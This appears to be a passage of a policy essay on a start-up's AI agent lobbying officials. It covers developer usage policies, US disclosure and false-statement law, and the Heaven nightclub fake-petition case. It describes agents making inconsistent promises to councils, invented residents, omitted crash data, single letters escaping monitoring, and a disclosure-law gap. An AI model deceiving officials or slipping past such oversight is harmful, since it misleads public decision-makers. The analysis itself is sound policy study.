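Approval does little good unless the employee reads what the agent writes. Reading 400 submissions a week at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours. If the employee has ten hours a week to spare, the firm has to limit the agent to 40 submissions a week.

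In Nay's 2023 lobbying experiment, a model wrote a letter for the drug company Alkermes about a bill that would make Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, negotiate drug prices. The letter declared the company's support for the bill, a mistake a careful reader would catch, since negotiation would tend to lower a drugmaker's income. The letter, reproduced in *Large Language Models as Lobbyists*, ended with a space for the general counsel's signature and did not mention that a model had written it.

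Checking each letter separately would miss problems that involve several letters. For example, the agent could tell twelve councils that the firm hopes to build its next depot in their city, and each letter might look fine to an employee. To catch this, the firm would need to keep a list of everything the agent has promised.

Disclosing an AI's role could make officials less willing to listen. In February 2026, California State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill that would allow public agencies to ignore comments generated by AI. A firm that labelled an accurate comment as AI-generated could then have it ignored, while a firm that hid the AI's role would still be heard. Such a rule works only if agencies can detect undisclosed AI use.

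### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

The start-up's choice of model also affects what its agent may do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, ban political campaigning, lobbying, impersonation and deceit. OpenAI also requires human review before its models automate high-stakes submissions in areas such as product safety, and sometimes grants partners exceptions.

OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may use OpenAI's models for research, internal memos and help with speeches that a person will give, but not to generate messages tailored to particular voters, even if somebody reviews each one. Uber's in-app messages about Proposition 22 would probably have broken this rule if an OpenAI model had written them. The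 article does not define lobbying, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a petition for an exemption.

Anthropic had a similar ban in its June 2024 policy, which barred attempts to influence the decisions of officials, legislators or regulators. After Anthropic reconsidered the ban in August 2025, its policy prohibited political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters, according to Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*.

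Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now bars users from hiding who is behind messages meant to influence officials, faking grassroots support, or sending officials mass automated messages that "conceal their artificial origin". Users are also responsible for what their agents do.

| What the agent does | OpenAI's usage policies | Anthropic's usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a regulator's question | Probably allowed, with human review of safety filings | Allowed if accurate |
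| Comments on a proposed rule | Probably barred as lobbying | Allowed if accurate and open about the firm's role |
| Asks customers to write in | Barred in ballot campaigns, and probably otherwise | Allowed if the customers are real and the firm's role is clear |
| Chooses the friendliest jurisdiction | No specific rule | No specific rule |

OpenAI's policy is close to the boundary that allows applications and bars lobbying. Anthropic's is close to allowing open lobbying, but it doesn't generally require human approval.

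The companies also publish guidance for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using the company's models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, found these firm limits unchanged in the October 2026 revision. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the revision's five values is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An agent following the guidance could send a councillor evidence but shouldn't trick her.

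OpenAI also changed its guidance on side effects, which nobody could override before, so that users now can. This matters if the agent's owner would regard a political campaign as a side effect of opening in fifty cities. Mowshowitz disliked the change, though the answer he got from an AI model was that it would make no practical difference.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It asks Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Writing persuasively for a client doesn't count as lying, so Claude could draft a one-sided letter for the start-up. The constitution also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, and to consider whether the process is fair, the power remains accountable, and the action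 is done openly. Ordinary lobbying can pass these tests, but doctored safety files and invented residents fail them.

Models don't always follow such guidance. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied 84 percent of the time on average and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 79 percent. GPT-4.1 did worse on rules such as avoiding political manipulation. Both models are old, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models.

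Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop testing models for persuasion risk before release and instead rely on its terms of service and monitoring after release. Monitoring could probably spot thousands of similar messages, but a single letter to a councillor would be harder to spot because it looks much like any other business letter.

### Does anyone have to disclose an AI's lobbying?

In the United States, the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act defines a lobbyist as a person who is paid by a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their work time for that client on lobbying over three months. A company with its own lobbyists must register if it also spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

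An AI agent almost certainly isn't an "individual" under the Act. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that an AI system couldn't be an inventor because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being. No court appears to have decided the question for lobbying.

Suppose the agent writes 200 letters to the FAA's politically appointed head, and the chief executive spends 25 hours of a 500-hour quarter approving them. That is 5 percent of the executive's time, too little to make the executive a lobbyist, so the firm has no lobbyist and does not have to register, however much it spends on the agent. A firm that hired a person to write the same letters would probably have to register. A firm that already had a registered lobbyist would have to report its lobbying costs, presumably including the cost of the agent, but would not have to report that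 an AI wrote the letters.

Congress could close this gap by requiring firms to register once they pass a certain number of contacts or amount of spending, whether a person or an AI does the work. In 2023, when AI was mostly helping human lobbyists, Nay asked how to amend disclosure law and warned that human oversight might gradually shrink. The federal Act also doesn't cover city councils, which have their own rules or none. California restricts bots that hide what they are only when they are trying to sell something or influence an election, so the law wouldn't cover a deceptive email to a councillor about a launch site.

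### False statements and the Heaven nightclub

Lying to the government can be a crime no matter who drafts the lie. Under US federal law, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency, or conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme, can face up to five years in prison. The FAA's rules for small drones also forbid fraudulent or intentionally false records.

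These offences depend on what somebody knew. A manager who tells the AI agent to leave out the crashes is guilty, and one who deliberately avoids finding out may be too. A manager who trusts an incomplete summary probably isn't. A company usually commits such a crime through its employees or other people acting for it, and it is unclear whether a court would treat software the same way.

English licensing law is stricter because it also covers recklessness. The case of Heaven, a London nightclub, shows how it applies to invented residents. In 2024 the police asked Westminster City Council to review the club's licence, and the council received many emails that appeared to come from unhappy neighbours. It also received a petition with more than 2,000 signatures, including 144 from people called Ryan and 128 from people called Zoe, according to John Gaunt & Partners' *Heaven*, an account by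 the club's barrister, Philip Kolvin.

The council admitted all of this as evidence without investigating, so the club's owner and lawyers had to show that the residents were invented while also defending the licence. The committee then disregarded the emails and petition. Police traced two emails to a local businessman, who pleaded guilty to knowingly or recklessly making a false statement. Attitude, a British magazine, reported that he received a 12-month conditional discharge, meaning no punishment unless he reoffended, and had to pay £85 in costs and a £26 surcharge.

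John Gaunt & Partners dates the plea to 16 April 2025, but the year appears to be wrong. *Westminster resident pleads guilty to falsifying statements in attempt to shutter Heaven* (Townsend, 2026) reported the plea on 17 April 2026 as news from the day before, and *Heaven nightclub*, from the barrister's chambers, 11KBW, also gives 2026. 11KBW calls the case the first known conviction for making a false statement under the Licensing Act 2003.

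AI's role is less certain. Kolvin said AI had plainly written the emails, and detection software gave a similar result, though such software makes mistakes. The prosecutors did not mention AI in court and didn't need to, because the offence was pretending to be other people.

A similar case against the start-up could depend on whether its manager was reckless. An employee who approves hundreds of AI-written statements without reading them is more likely to be liable under a recklessness standard than under one that requires knowledge. That gives the firm a reason to limit the agent's output. But the police linked only two of the many emails to a culprit, and the penalty was small, so the law alone is a weak deterrent. A rival could also use this kind of fraud against the start-up by inventing neighbours who object to its launch site.

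### The case for letting AI lobby

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects firms' right to petition the government. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railways had not broken antitrust law by campaigning for laws that would hurt trucking companies, even though the railways had hidden their part in some of the publicity. An AI agent has no such right, but a law against using one to write to officials could restrict the firm's right. A developer's usage policy doesn't raise this problem, because the First Amendment limits only the government.

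Officials also need information that firms have. The FAA can't judge a collision-avoidance system without flight data, and a small firm may have no one free to turn that data into a clear submission. Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence in their comments to agencies than other groups did, and AI could help them cite more. A ban would make it harder for firms to provide such information and would do little about what they withhold.

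A ban on AI lobbying would hurt small firms most, because large companies would still have their human lobbyists. Suppose a start-up wants an exemption worth $5 million. If lobbying costs $74,000, as it did for the median newcomer in Kerr and colleagues' study, it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of approval by about 1.5 percentage points. If an agent cuts the cost to $10,000, a rise of 0.2 points is enough. Nay argued that AI could also help non-profits and individual citizens, though he thought campaign donations were probably more influential than anything a language model writes.

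Lobbying would also become cheaper for the start-up's opponents. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that lets a resident object to housing and automatically sends the objection to every project under review. Residents who dislike drones could use a similar service, which would ease the organising problem that Olson described. But if everyone sends more messages, nobody may gain an advantage, and officials will have far more to read.

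Cabaldon argues that public comment depends on taking a little effort, because the effort shows officials how much people care. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, fears that AI comments will make officials trust all comments less, and that new checks will then discourage real people from commenting. Kolvin recommends treating AI use as a sign of risk and doing basic checks that the person commenting exists, while accepting that someone who struggles with formal English may use AI honestly.

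The argument for small firms therefore supports one well-documented submission more strongly than a thousand letters. The start-up has flight data that officials can check, and an agent can usefully help explain it to them. Officials learn little from mass messages except that someone had the money to send them.

Nay also worries that AI could gradually change the law in ways that people don't want, even if no AI system seeks power. He thinks law is the best record of what a society has democratically decided, and that AI systems should learn how to behave from it. If AI also has a large part in writing the law, that record becomes less reliable. One drone firm's petition would hardly affect the record, but thousands of firms' agents might, even if each acts lawfully. No single firm can prevent that by setting boundaries for its own agent.
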